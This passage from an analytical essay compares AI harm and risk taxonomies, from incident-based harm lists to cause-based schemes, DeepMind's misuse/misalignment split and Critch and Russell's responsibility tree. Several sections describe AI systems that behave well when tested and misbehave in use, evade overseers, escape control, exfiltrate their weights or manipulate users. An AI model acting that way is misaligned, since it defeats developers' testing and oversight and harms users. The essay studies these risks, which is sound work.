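Shelby et al. also concede that any taxonomy leads people to act on some issues over others, and that theirs could limit its users' imagination. A product team that has worked through all 20 sub-types may stop looking for other harms. Shelby et al. drew on sources that were mostly academic, in English and Western in outlook, and deliberately prioritized harms that marginalized communities had described.

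The definitions reflect that emphasis. Allocative harm must affect historically marginalized groups, and quality-of-service harm requires a difference between groups. A tax assistant that misreads everybody's forms equally often fits neither definition. The Philadelphia grandmother is also hard to place. The nearest sub-type is "economic loss", but it belongs to allocative harm, and her $6,000 was stolen by a thief, not allocated by a system. These gaps come from the literature the team reviewed and the concepts it chose, not from sorting by harm, since a list of harms could easily include a heading for stolen money.

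### A list made from incident reports

Abercrombie and colleagues wanted the AIAAIC taxonomy to be a list that journalists, campaigners and ordinary citizens could use to report what had happened to them. More than 25 volunteers began work in June 2023, drawing on over 1,500 incidents and controversies in the AIAAIC archive. Abercrombie and colleagues call the approach "outside-in" because it starts with reports of damage and derives categories from them, whereas an "inside-out" taxonomy would start from the system's vulnerabilities.

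They also tested the categories between February and April 2024 by making over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents, comparing the answers and rewriting definitions where annotators disagreed. All the annotators belonged to the working group, so the exercise doesn't show whether a member of the public would understand the categories.

The nine types are autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. The injured pedestrian now clearly fits under physical harm. The grandmother's loss is financial, and if the caller copied her granddaughter's voice, the granddaughter is a second victim, because impersonation is classed as a harm to autonomy. But inequality is less conspicuous in this list. Discrimination, which shapes three of Shelby and colleagues' five types, is only one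 of 69 specific harms here, and stereotyping is another, under a different type.

The two lists overlap more than is clear from their headings. In a comparison of published taxonomies, Abercrombie and colleagues find eight of their own nine types of harm in Shelby and colleagues' list, all except reputational harm. But Shelby and colleagues also include reputational harm, under diminished health and well-being.

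Each list leaves out harms that are missing from its sources. Researchers may neglect harms that nobody in their field studies, and newspapers may neglect harms that develop slowly or happen to people whom reporters rarely meet. Neither source includes harms that have never happened and that nobody has written about. Abercrombie and colleagues chose to focus on documented and near-term harms.

### Near misses, dangerous capabilities and deception

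Suppose an automatic door fails to detect a wheelchair during a fire drill, and a coworker forces it open in time. Nobody is hurt, so there may be nothing to record under Shelby and colleagues' definition, even though a safety engineer would badly want to know about the failure.

Near misses are fairly easy to accommodate, because it is usually clear what almost happened and to whom. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur. Editors at the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, fill in a field for the "harmed / nearly harmed party". Either method allows the door's failure to go under physical injury, with a note that the injury didn't happen. Abercrombie and colleagues let annotators mark a harm as "actual" or "potential", but the "potential" tag fits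 near misses less well because it requires reports to suggest that a harm is reasonably likely to occur, and the danger in a near miss may already be over.

Dangerous capabilities are harder to classify by harm. If a developer's tests show that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a chemical weapon, the model has still caused no harm in Shelby and colleagues' sense, because it has not been deployed. An annotator could try the "potential" tag, but would have to choose which harm to attach it to, and loss of life, political instability and damage to public health would all be reasonable guesses. A small chance of an enormous harm may also never meet the tag's threshold of "reasonably likely". The closest fit in the AIAAIC list is "violence/armed conflict", whose definition mentions the development of biological and chemical weapons. It fits because the definition describes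 what someone does with the system, which is a cause.

A system that deceives its developers fits worst. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it detects a test but copies customers' data once it is in use. The AIAAIC list defines loss of autonomy to include an organization's loss of the ability to make informed decisions, which describes the developer's position. But Abercrombie and colleagues define harm as damage to third parties, and the developer is hardly a third party to its own model. More importantly, the deception matters because it puts every reassuring test result in doubt, not because of the developer's loss. When customers are eventually harmed, their case goes under loss of privacy, together with leaks caused by ordinary bugs.

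### Whether the list has room for a catastrophe

Shelby and colleagues' social system harms include the use of algorithms as weapons of war, the destabilization of governments and "flash crashes", in which automated trading makes markets collapse within minutes. A war or an economic collapse would therefore fit in this category, but imperfectly. They describe social system harms as often indirect and as accumulating from many systems over time, while a catastrophe may be sudden and have one identifiable cause. If a catastrophe killed millions of people, the deaths would also belong under diminished health and well-being, an interpersonal harm.

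The AIAAIC list is more explicit, defining "loss of life" to include both suicide and extinction, so one user's death and human extinction fall under the same heading. The categories describe the kind of damage but not the amount. Shelby and colleagues warn against using their list to quantify the overall degree of harm a system may pose.

Other researchers have added the missing information as separate attributes. Khan and Prithula record how long a harm lasts and whether it is reversible, which would separate extinction from a flash crash. Vei and colleagues, who worked with AIAAIC's incident data, rank harms by severity without giving them numerical scores, partly because curators often score the same incident differently. They conclude that political and physical harms most urgently need attention.

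Rating harms by severity would put extinction at the top. But a government couldn't use that rating to decide whether to guard against terrorists, faulty software or a system that resists being switched off, which call for quite different precautions.

### Causes inside lists of harms

Pownall and Kanayama complain that many published lists of harms aren't really lists of harms. Besides Microsoft's "inadequate fail-safes", they cite a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that lists "security breaches" alongside monetary loss and reputational damage. They also object that the International AI Safety Report, prepared for the 2025 Paris summit, described AIAAIC's taxonomy as a taxonomy of hazards. Pownall founded AIAAIC and helped write the taxonomy, so he has a stake, but headings such as "bodily injury" plainly refer to harms.

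They believe this confusion lets a company appear responsible by talking about speculative risks while avoiding questions about people it has already hurt. They want policymakers to separate risks from harms and deal with present harms without letting long-term dangers overshadow them.

Their argument conflates the distinction between past and future with the distinction between cause and effect. They separate harm from risk by time, so that harm has already happened and risk lies in the future. But the problem with "inadequate fail-safes" is that it is a cause. If a robot that lacks a fail-safe today breaks someone's leg next year, the broken leg is a future harm, while the missing fail-safe is a present cause. A list could strictly separate causes from effects and still include future harms, as the AIAAIC list does with its "potential" tag.

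Microsoft's *Types of harm* is also more orderly than the complaint suggests. It lists "inadequate fail-safes" under "physical injury", which is under "risk of injury". The entry comes with questions for designers, such as when a human could intervene, and the example of a wheelchair user trapped behind an automatic door. The headings name harms, and the entry names one way a product could cause them. This helps designers, who can do little with the words "physical injury" alone. But the column containing the entry is titled "Harm", so anyone who counted its entries as harms would be counting some causes.

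A simple fix is to give causes their own column, as in an adaptation of Microsoft's framework, *List of Harms*, on the website of machine learning researcher Hilde Weerts. It lists "inadequate testing" as a hazard and "injury" as the corresponding harm. The extra column also shows that one hazard can lead to several harms. "Social bias" appears five times, each with a different harm, such as unfair allocation or stereotyping.

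Even the critics' own list includes causes. The AIAAIC taxonomy lists "over-reliance" as a psychological harm but defines it as an excessive belief in a technology that results in addiction, anxiety and other damage. Khan and Prithula's 66 harms include "exposure to cyberattack".

Some of this is unavoidable, because harm to one party can cause harm to another. Losing a job hurts the worker, and AIAAIC's definition of "societal destabilisation" lists job losses as a cause. A reasonable rule would be to keep a heading only if it describes damage to somebody even when nothing further happens. Job loss would stay, while inadequate fail-safes and exposure to cyberattack would move to the column for hazards.

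Pownall and Kanayama's worry about accountability can also support the opposite conclusion. A lawyer for an injured person would want to show both the harm ("bodily injury") and what the manufacturer neglected to do ("inadequate fail-safes").

Several members of Shelby's team have since added causes to their scheme. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) keeps the five types of harm but adds two steps before them. An attribute is an observable property of a system, and a hazard is a condition in which that property moves outside acceptable limits. For a lending model, the attribute could be how approvals are distributed, the hazard could be an unequal distribution between groups, and the harm could be that people don't get loans.

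They applied this chain to 791 measures of fairness, privacy and similar qualities, taken from 257 papers, nearly all published before late 2023. Of these measures, 57 percent covered the model, 43 percent its output, and only 25 percent how people interacted with that output (some covered more than one). For each type of harm, researchers had usually considered only a few hazards. An error count can show that a speech recognizer mishears Black speakers more often, but only a study of the speakers will show how much effort they put into getting it to recognize their words.

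## Sorting by cause: misuse, accident, structure and misalignment

Shelby and her colleagues started with harms and later added causes. Researchers who worry about AI catastrophes have mostly started with causes, and by 2019 many recognized just two, misuse and accident. Typical examples were deepfakes made for political disruption (misuse) and a crash by a self-driving car that misread its surroundings (accident).

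In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that dividing risks into misuse and accidents tends to pick out only "the last step in a causal chain leading up to a harm", meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They feared that people who look only at that step would consider only remedies that act there, such as ethics guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits, and miss chances to intervene earlier.

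The division also leaves out harm from a technology that works as designed and that nobody abuses. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the European railroads of 1914. According to one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a world war. Historians still debate how much the railroads mattered, but if this account is right, the railroads contributed to the war while working as designed.

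### A test for structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this third kind of cause structure, and they identify it by asking what would have to change for the risk to fall. The answer for misuse is a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, and for an accident it is how patient, competent or careful an engineer is. Both answers concern a single agent, whereas a structural risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

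AI can both affect and be affected by structure, meaning the environment and incentives that shape people's decisions. For example, a country with nuclear weapons deters attack because it could still strike back after being hit. If AI helped a rival track its submarines and missiles, the country might feel pressure in a crisis to fire first, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The war that followed need not involve any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see similar effects in the economy, where AI may favor big companies or make it more attractive to replace workers with machines.

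Existing structures also shape how people build and use AI. Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. An army that knows such weapons are accident-prone may adopt them anyway because it fears losing.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of this second direction is a crash in early 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash an ordinary technical accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to have prevented the collision. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress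 a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

Each cause in this chain suggests a different remedy. A faulty vision system calls for better engineering, and a disabled brake for more careful engineers. Market pressure calls for measures that bind every company at once, such as the regulation and legal liability that Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to. They also want the engineers and ethicists who advise on AI policy to be joined by historians and social scientists, many of whom have spent their careers studying how bad outcomes arise without anyone wanting them.

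The Uber crash does not quite pass their own test, though. If the people responsible for the brake had left it on, the pedestrian would probably have lived, but another team under the same pressure might still have made a similar choice. The test therefore works better for a class of events than for a single one. Someone who reads incident reports one at a time can nearly always find a person who could have prevented the harm by acting differently, and so may never record a structural cause.

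### Four sources of catastrophe

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside expanded the list to four sources. They work at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and wrote for a wide audience about events that could devastate very large numbers of people. They assign each source a "proximate cause", listed in the second column here.

| Source | Proximate cause | Example | Some suggested remedies |
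|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists use AI to create a deadly pathogen | Better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Rival armies or companies rush to hand decisions to unsafe systems | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | A laboratory accidentally leaks a dangerous system | Audits, several layers of defense, better information security |
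| Rogue AIs | Internal | A system behaves well in tests and later pursues its own goals | Research on control, a ban on the riskiest uses, an international off-switch |

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* introduces malicious use with an attack that involved no AI. In 1995 members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a poisonous liquid on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The cult wanted to bring about the end of the world, and the paper warns that AI could give people with such intent the skill to act on it. In 2022 researchers took a system for designing medicines and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons.

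Rogue AIs are the clearest addition to the two older categories. Under the earlier scheme, a system that deliberately evades its overseers would count as an accident, as would a self-driving car that fails to see a pedestrian. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the evasive system to Volkswagen's cars, which ran cleanly only when their engine software detected an emissions test. Because improving the usual tests may not expose such a system, Hendrycks and colleagues think rogue AI calls for a larger share of technical work than the other three sources of risk.

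They also shifted the cause of accidents from the machine to the organization around it. Their precedents are Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and their remedies concern safety culture more than code. The Uber engineers would fit in this category, but they would also fit under the AI race, since they were worried about competitors.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the sources interact. In one of their scenarios, a race leads a company to save money on information security, someone leaks one of its systems, and a malicious person uses it. This attack belongs under three of the four headings. The word "proximate" doesn't help, because the race is the most distant cause in the scenario. Listing near and distant causes together helps with prevention, since a government could break the chain at any of the three points. But it makes the list a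 poor basis for counting, because nobody can say how much of the danger comes from races and how much from malice when the same attack needs both.

### DeepMind's question: who intends the harm?

In April 2025, Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind Weidinger and colleagues' list of harms, published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts risks by their source. The paper deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), for example a system that matches the top one percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Dafoe, who had by then joined the laboratory, is a co-author.

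| Area | What happens | Key driver | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | Keep dangerous capabilities out of the user's hands |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | Train the system under better oversight, and contain it in case the training fails |
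| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it would | The real world is complex | Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or systems interact, and no single one is at fault | Incentives and culture | New norms or institutions, usually different for each problem |

Shah and colleagues chose these areas to group dangers that similar remedies can address. They therefore sort by which actor, if any, has bad intent, rather than by domains such as cyberattacks or loss of human control. For example, a terrorist might deliberately release a system that nobody can stop, a system might escape on its own, or people might gradually hand so many decisions to machines that they can no longer take them back. A harm-centered list would probably put all three together, because each could leave humanity powerless. Shah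 and colleagues put the first under misuse, the second under misalignment and the third under structural risks, because they expect the measures that stop a terrorist from building a weapon to work against the first but not the other two.

To prevent misuse, a developer first tests whether a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors what users ask for and may limit access to vetted customers. The developer also has to guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them can remove the other protections. A team of testers then tries to get around these safeguards.

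Vetting customers does nothing against misalignment, where the danger comes from the system itself. The main difficulty is that a person may be unable to tell whether a more capable system's answers are good. One proposal is to have two copies of the model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge, so the judge can penalize errors they would have overlooked. If training fails anyway, a second line of defense is to limit the model's access and monitor it constantly, as one would an employee who may be a spy.

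These remedies overlap more than the table suggests. Monitoring and access limits appear under both misuse and misalignment, although the limits apply to the user in the first case and the system in the second. Some dangers combine misuse and misalignment. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights out of the laboratory, and Shah and colleagues would then use measures from both areas. They say the four areas are "not a categorization", since they overlap and don't cover everything.

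Reducing one source of risk can also increase another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a user who wants to kill people. A developer who tracked only misalignment could therefore record progress while the total risk increased. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that alignment without this side effect is possible in principle.

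### What counts as knowing and intending

Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what a system "knows", which they define very broadly. A system is misaligned if it causes harm for reasons that lie within the system or its training and that its designers would not endorse. It makes a mistake if the harm results from circumstances it had no information about. For example, an assistant makes a mistake if it tells a joke about death to someone at a funeral and had no information about the funeral. A lending program is misaligned if it rejects applicants from a minority because some part of the model lowers their scores, even though the program has no plan and hides nothing.

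This makes misalignment a wide category. It includes both the biased lending program and a system that schemes against its developers, though only the second is well described as an adversary. The two share a remedy in principle, because an overseer with access to all the information the model contains could detect either problem.

The definitions also depend heavily on the developer's intent. Misuse, misalignment and mistakes are all harms that the developer didn't want. If a company builds a chatbot to cheat its own customers, the developer wants the harm, so the case fits none of the three. It isn't structural either, because one company is clearly at fault. The omission is understandable in a plan that a developer wrote for its own safety work, but a regulator who adopted the four areas would need to add a fifth. The Uber engineers are also hard to place, since they didn't want the crash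 but knew about the brake. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's 2023 scheme, which sorts by responsibility, gives willful indifference its own category.

Shah and colleagues define structural risks with a stricter version of the 2019 test. A harm is structural if no change to a single person's behavior, or to a single system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented it. They leave structural risks out of their plan because a developer can rarely create the institutions that such problems require. They also leave out mistakes, because they think ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely. The exceptions they worry about most are military systems, which an army may deploy under competitive pressure, and automated research that invents something dangerous without anyone realizing it.

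### Three groups in the International AI Safety Report

More than 100 experts, under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. It has three groups of risks:

- Malicious use covers criminal activity with AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
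- Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks cover effects on the labor market and on human autonomy.

In this report, a chatbot that invents a legal precedent and a system that escapes all human control are both malfunctions, whereas Shah and colleagues would generally call the first a mistake and the second misalignment. The report's "systemic" risks are similar to "structural" risks but not the same. They come from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy, so they include how AI affects social and economic structures but not how those structures affect AI. The report instead covers competitive pressure on developers in its chapter on risk management, as an obstacle to safety work. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

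*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter written at the French Center for AI Safety, also has three groups: misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. It sorts risks by who or what bears the main responsibility. It treats accidents, races between developers and corporate indifference as "risk amplifiers" that make every other risk more likely and more severe, rather than as separate categories. This avoids listing a race next to the malicious use that it makes easier. But a plain accident with no misuse, misalignment or social upheaval behind it has nothing to amplify, so it has no obvious place in the scheme.

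The five schemes use similar words, but they put the same causes in different places:

| Scheme | A person intends harm | A system pursues aims its makers did not want | A system simply errs | Competition erodes safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Accident | Structure |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Rogue AIs | Mostly organizational risks | AI race |
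| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment | Mistakes | Structural risks |
| Grey and Segerie | Misuse | Misalignment | Amplifier | Amplifier |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Malfunctions | No risk category |

The schemes all treat deliberate harm by a person as a separate category (the first column), but they differ on how to classify nearly all other harm. A statistic on "accidents" would therefore mean little without the scheme used to define them.

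The structural and systemic categories are also odd in that they largely contain harms. The international report's two headings there are labor market impacts and risks to human autonomy. Grey and Segerie list mass unemployment and enfeeblement, meaning that people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. Shah and colleagues' examples include growing inequality and a weaker sense of achievement. Authors probably name what people would lose because a diffuse cause has no culprit or faulty part to name. As a result, even a source-centered taxonomy sorts partly by harm in these categories.

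### The dispute over "accident"

Machine learning researcher David Krueger thinks the older division into accident and misuse is harmful. He objected to it in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

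Krueger thinks "accident" suggests an effect that nobody could have predicted, which excuses developers who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. He thinks "misuse" suggests a villain who got what he wanted, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, the real problem is that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. He considers the large majority of existential risk from AI structural, like climate change. He later added that he objects more to treating the two words as the only options than to either word itself.

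Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, replied that calling something an "accident" does not excuse anyone when a product is involved. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" was more likely to excuse people, because it suggests that no particular person or organization did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, even though incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

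Shah is right about the word "accident". Steven Byrnes, another researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island assigned lots of blame. But Krueger's worry doesn't depend on the word. If competition led to a bad safety record at Boeing or Uber, blaming the company, however fairly, would leave its rivals under the same pressure.

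Byrnes also defended the distinction between outcomes people wanted and outcomes they didn't. In his experience, newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone assume that somebody must order it to, and he needs a quick way to say that he means something else. But he agreed that misuse and accident don't cover everything. Suppose two countries at war each tell an AI system to help them win, and together the systems kill all of humanity. Neither system did anything its generals hadn't wanted, and Byrnes would not necessarily call either side a bad actor, so to him this is neither accident nor misuse.

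Rob Bensinger gave the example of a would-be dictator who tries to seize power with an AI system and loses control of it. Bensinger would call this an accident, because the man's wishes make no difference once he has lost control. Krueger's objection was about what people knew beforehand, while Bensinger was asking whether the system did what its makers intended. Much of the dispute arises because the word "accident" is used to cover both questions.

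Lawyers have finer terms for the first question. A comment under another post on the subject lists five degrees:

| Degree | What the person knew |
|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would follow as a side effect |
| Recklessness | Knew there was a chance of harm |
| Negligence | Should have known there was a chance |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know |

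On this scale, the Uber engineers were probably reckless, since they must have realized that a car without its emergency brake was more likely to hit someone. If this didn't occur to them, they were negligent. Either way, they fall between misuse and accident, where Krueger expects most of the danger. But the scale covers only what individuals knew, so it leaves out the chief executive's plans and the competitors' cars.

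That comment appears on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Krueger recommends as a primer. Jess Whittlestone and a coauthor argue there that structure is primarily a way of examining any risk, and only secondarily a category. They think it makes little sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural, which is what Krueger estimates. One can instead ask how much a given risk would fall if the incentives changed, and compare that with other ways of reducing it.

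Their examples show why the categories overlap. Researchers may release a language model because publishing helps their reputations, and someone else may then use it to spread misinformation, which is misuse with a structural cause. By contrast, companies and armies might hand more and more control to AI because they could not otherwise stay competitive. This could end badly without malice or incompetence, so it is neither misuse nor accident.

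In a later comment, the post's main author wrote that they now thought the labels caused more confusion than they were worth. When something goes wrong, the author argued, the reason can be malice, incompetence or incentives, and it is often a complicated mixture of all three. One could call a case misuse if it was "mostly" malice, but it is unclear what "mostly" would mean.

That goes too far for anyone who has to choose a remedy. As a commenter on Krueger's post observed about guns, safety protocols can prevent an actor from firing a real gun that he took for a prop, but they won't prevent a school shooting. But if malice, incompetence and incentives can all contribute to one event, a record should have room for all three. In the earlier example, the invented taxi firms all cut testing to launch first. If a clerk files the resulting crashes under structure, the count of accidents will omit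 them, even though each crash was an accident. Two entries would avoid this, one for what the driver, engineer or system did and one for the pressures behind it.

### What sorting by cause leaves out

None of these schemes takes account of who was hurt. In their account of the Uber crash, Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain the engineers' fears and the chief executive's plans but don't mention that the victim was a pedestrian. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* even wrongly describes the victim as the car's passenger. The analysis of incentives would be the same whoever had died, but the distinction matters for other purposes because a pedestrian, unlike a passenger, has not chosen to be involved with an experimental car.

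Sorting by cause also makes it hard to see whether a harm falls evenly across groups, as the average error rate does in speech recognition. Suppose a bank's program wrongly rejects 100 of 10,000 loan applicants, and 90 of those 100 belong to a minority that makes up a tenth of all applicants. Listing the rejections only by cause would not show this disparity.

Sorting by cause doesn't reveal this imbalance. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, the case is misalignment if the model itself marks minority applicants down. It could also be a mistake, if the program never receives records of rent payments and minority applicants are more likely to rent their homes. Those 90 people suffer the same loss and inequality either way. Shelby and colleagues' list would put both cases under allocative harm, where an analyst could find them together.

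Measures of severity don't fill this gap. Grey and Segerie add severity as a second dimension, ranging from harm to individuals, through catastrophes that affect about a tenth of the world's population, to existential disasters. This records how many people suffer but not which ones. Shah and colleagues cover only events that significantly harm humanity, and they give a self-driving car crash as an example of an event too small to count. The pedestrian's death is therefore outside their scope, whatever its cause.

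Some omissions result from choices about scope, not from sorting by cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental damage. The 2025 edition covered them with much the same three groups. Even within the narrower scope, the categories can hide differences between victims. Scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent all come under criminal activity, but the images disproportionately target women and children, and frauds like the call to the grandmother in Philadelphia often target old people.

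Hendrycks and colleagues do argue for attention to people whom AI is already harming. They warn that disinformation, cyberattacks, automation and concentrated power are doing damage now and could grow into a catastrophe, so anyone who wants to prevent one shouldn't ignore smaller harms. On this argument, present harms matter mainly because they could lead to larger ones. Their proposal to hold developers legally liable gives more attention to the people harmed, because a court would have to establish who was hurt and what each of them had lost.

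## A decision tree of responsibility: Critch and Russell

Shah and colleagues' scheme has no category for a company that builds a chatbot to cheat its own customers. Critch and Russell (2023), both at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to leave no such gaps in *TASRA* (short for "a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI"). They sort harms by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as one group, and whether they acted deliberately.

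The scheme covers any case where AI technology causes harm on the scale of a society, which includes harm to individuals if it is widespread enough. To classify a case, one answers these questions in order and stops at the first "no":

| Question | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
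| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Willful indifference |
| Were they mainly acting for a government? | 5. Criminal weaponization |
| (All five answers are yes) | 6. State weaponization |

If the company plans to cheat people on a large scale, the first four answers are yes and the last is no, so the chatbot is Type 5.

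### The six types

Type 1 covers harm that many parties cause together. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by over $1 trillion within minutes, though people reversed the damage. Critch and Russell illustrate most of the other types with invented stories and suggest remedies for each.

In one Type 2 story, a social media company has a program write large amounts of hate speech to test its filters. The collection leaks, and people who want to incite hatred start using it. In another, a chatbot that advises people on stress does well in a six-month trial and then becomes far more popular than its makers expected. Groups of friends get the same advice to distance themselves from their stressors, and many quit their jobs or colleges together. This problem did not show up in the trial because the trial had not recruited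 groups of friends. One remedy is to design systems that act more cautiously the more copies are running. For example, a bot can give one person a pleasant walk by sending them to Central Park at lunchtime, but the park would be terribly crowded if a million copies did the same.

In a Type 3 story, the makers expect their system to have a large, beneficial impact, but it turns out to be harmful. For example, an email assistant learns from how often people send its drafts. People send more of them when the assistant makes them nervous about offending someone, and over the years it makes a large part of the population distrustful. One partial remedy is an "assistance game", a way of training in which the system's objective is to satisfy the user's preferences, which it has to learn from the user's behavior. Deceiving the user would make that behavior less reliable as evidence. Assistance games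 don't settle what should happen when the system changes the user's preferences.

In the Type 4 story, a company's automated experiments show that it gains users by making them cause each other problems that only its product can solve. Some employees complain. An outside auditor finds nothing because nobody can interpret the system, and the company carries on. Critch and Russell recommend making such systems understandable to auditors and setting industry standards that companies cannot ignore.

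Types 5 and 6 both involve intended harm, committed by criminals in Type 5 and by states in Type 6. Program obfuscation, a technique from cryptography, could help prevent criminal use. Suppose a developer releases a program that describes pictures and wants it to refuse pictures of people. The developer can add a check that rejects them, but a hacker could remove it. Obfuscation would scramble the combined code so that it still gives the same answers but nobody can take it apart. In 2023 the rigorous methods were too inefficient to be practical. Obfuscation might also hinder states without strong AI laboratories. For powerful states, Critch and Russell suggest using AI to help negotiate treaties, which they admit may be a long shot.

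### What the tree takes from fault trees

Critch and Russell modeled their scheme on fault tree analysis, which engineers at Bell Labs developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile's launch controls. An engineer starts with one event to avoid, such as the failure of a main engine, and works backward to its causes, as Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues explain in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), written for NASA. "Gates" show how the causes combine. With an OR gate, any one cause is enough to produce the event, and with an AND gate, all of them have to occur.

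Suppose a patient gets an overdose if a dosing tool misplaces a decimal point or a nurse mistypes the patient's weight, and a pharmacist then misses the error. Engineers look for the smallest combinations of faults that would cause the event, which they call minimal cut sets. There are two here:

- the tool errs and the pharmacist misses it;
- the nurse errs and the pharmacist misses it.

In an example with invented figures, the tool errs once in 1,000 doses, the nurse errs twice in 1,000, and the pharmacist misses one error in ten. The two combinations have probabilities of 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 and 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002. Their sum, 0.0003, is very close to the exact probability of an overdose. Halving the pharmacist's misses would halve the risk, while a perfect dosing tool would reduce it by only a third.

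Critch and Russell borrowed the idea of starting from an event to avoid. They also borrowed the rule that if the branches at every fork cover all the possibilities, the end points do too. Their tree meets this condition because the answer to every question is either yes or no. Type 3, for example, consists of exactly those cases where the answers are yes, yes and no. Each series of answers leads to only one type, so on paper the types don't overlap either.

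An engineer's fault tree is usually not meant to be exhaustive. Stamatelatos and colleagues stress that it covers only the faults the analyst considers realistic. It can also show several faults acting together, whereas Critch and Russell put each harm under a single type, much as a key for identifying plants puts each plant under a single species.

The order of the questions therefore matters. Suppose a student writes a self-copying AI program to humiliate one classmate, and it shuts down hospitals across the country. The student meant harm but did not expect a major impact on society, so the case is Type 2, like the leaked hate speech, and the tree never reaches the question about intent. Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers. Of these, 16 fall under Type 1, 8 under Type 2, 4 under Type 3, 2 under Type 4, and 1 each under Types 5 and 6. Some combinations could hardly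 occur, but the early types are still likely to contain the most varied cases.

Critch and Russell warn that covering every case doesn't make a taxonomy useful. For example, sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would cover every harm but wouldn't help anyone. They think a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. Critch (2023) announced the paper in a short forum post, also titled *TASRA*, and conceded that many of the paper's ideas would not be new to readers there. He hoped the paper would persuade other people that logically exhaustive arguments are a good way to find risks.

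The tree's questions are useful. A developer who asks what would happen if a product became ten times as popular as planned may well notice a danger that nobody had listed. But this benefit comes from the choice of question, so a list with gaps could help that developer just as much if it included the same one.

### The quarrel with Yampolskiy's scheme

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, had already sorted AI dangers by two criteria, the cause and whether the system became dangerous before or after deployment. *The AI risk repository* (2024) later took this scheme as its starting point for classifying causes. His examples include these:

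| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | An army builds robot soldiers | A hacker reverses a medical system's goal, so it tries to maximize cancer cases |
| By mistake | Designers give a system goals that conflict with human values | A system misunderstands a spoken command |
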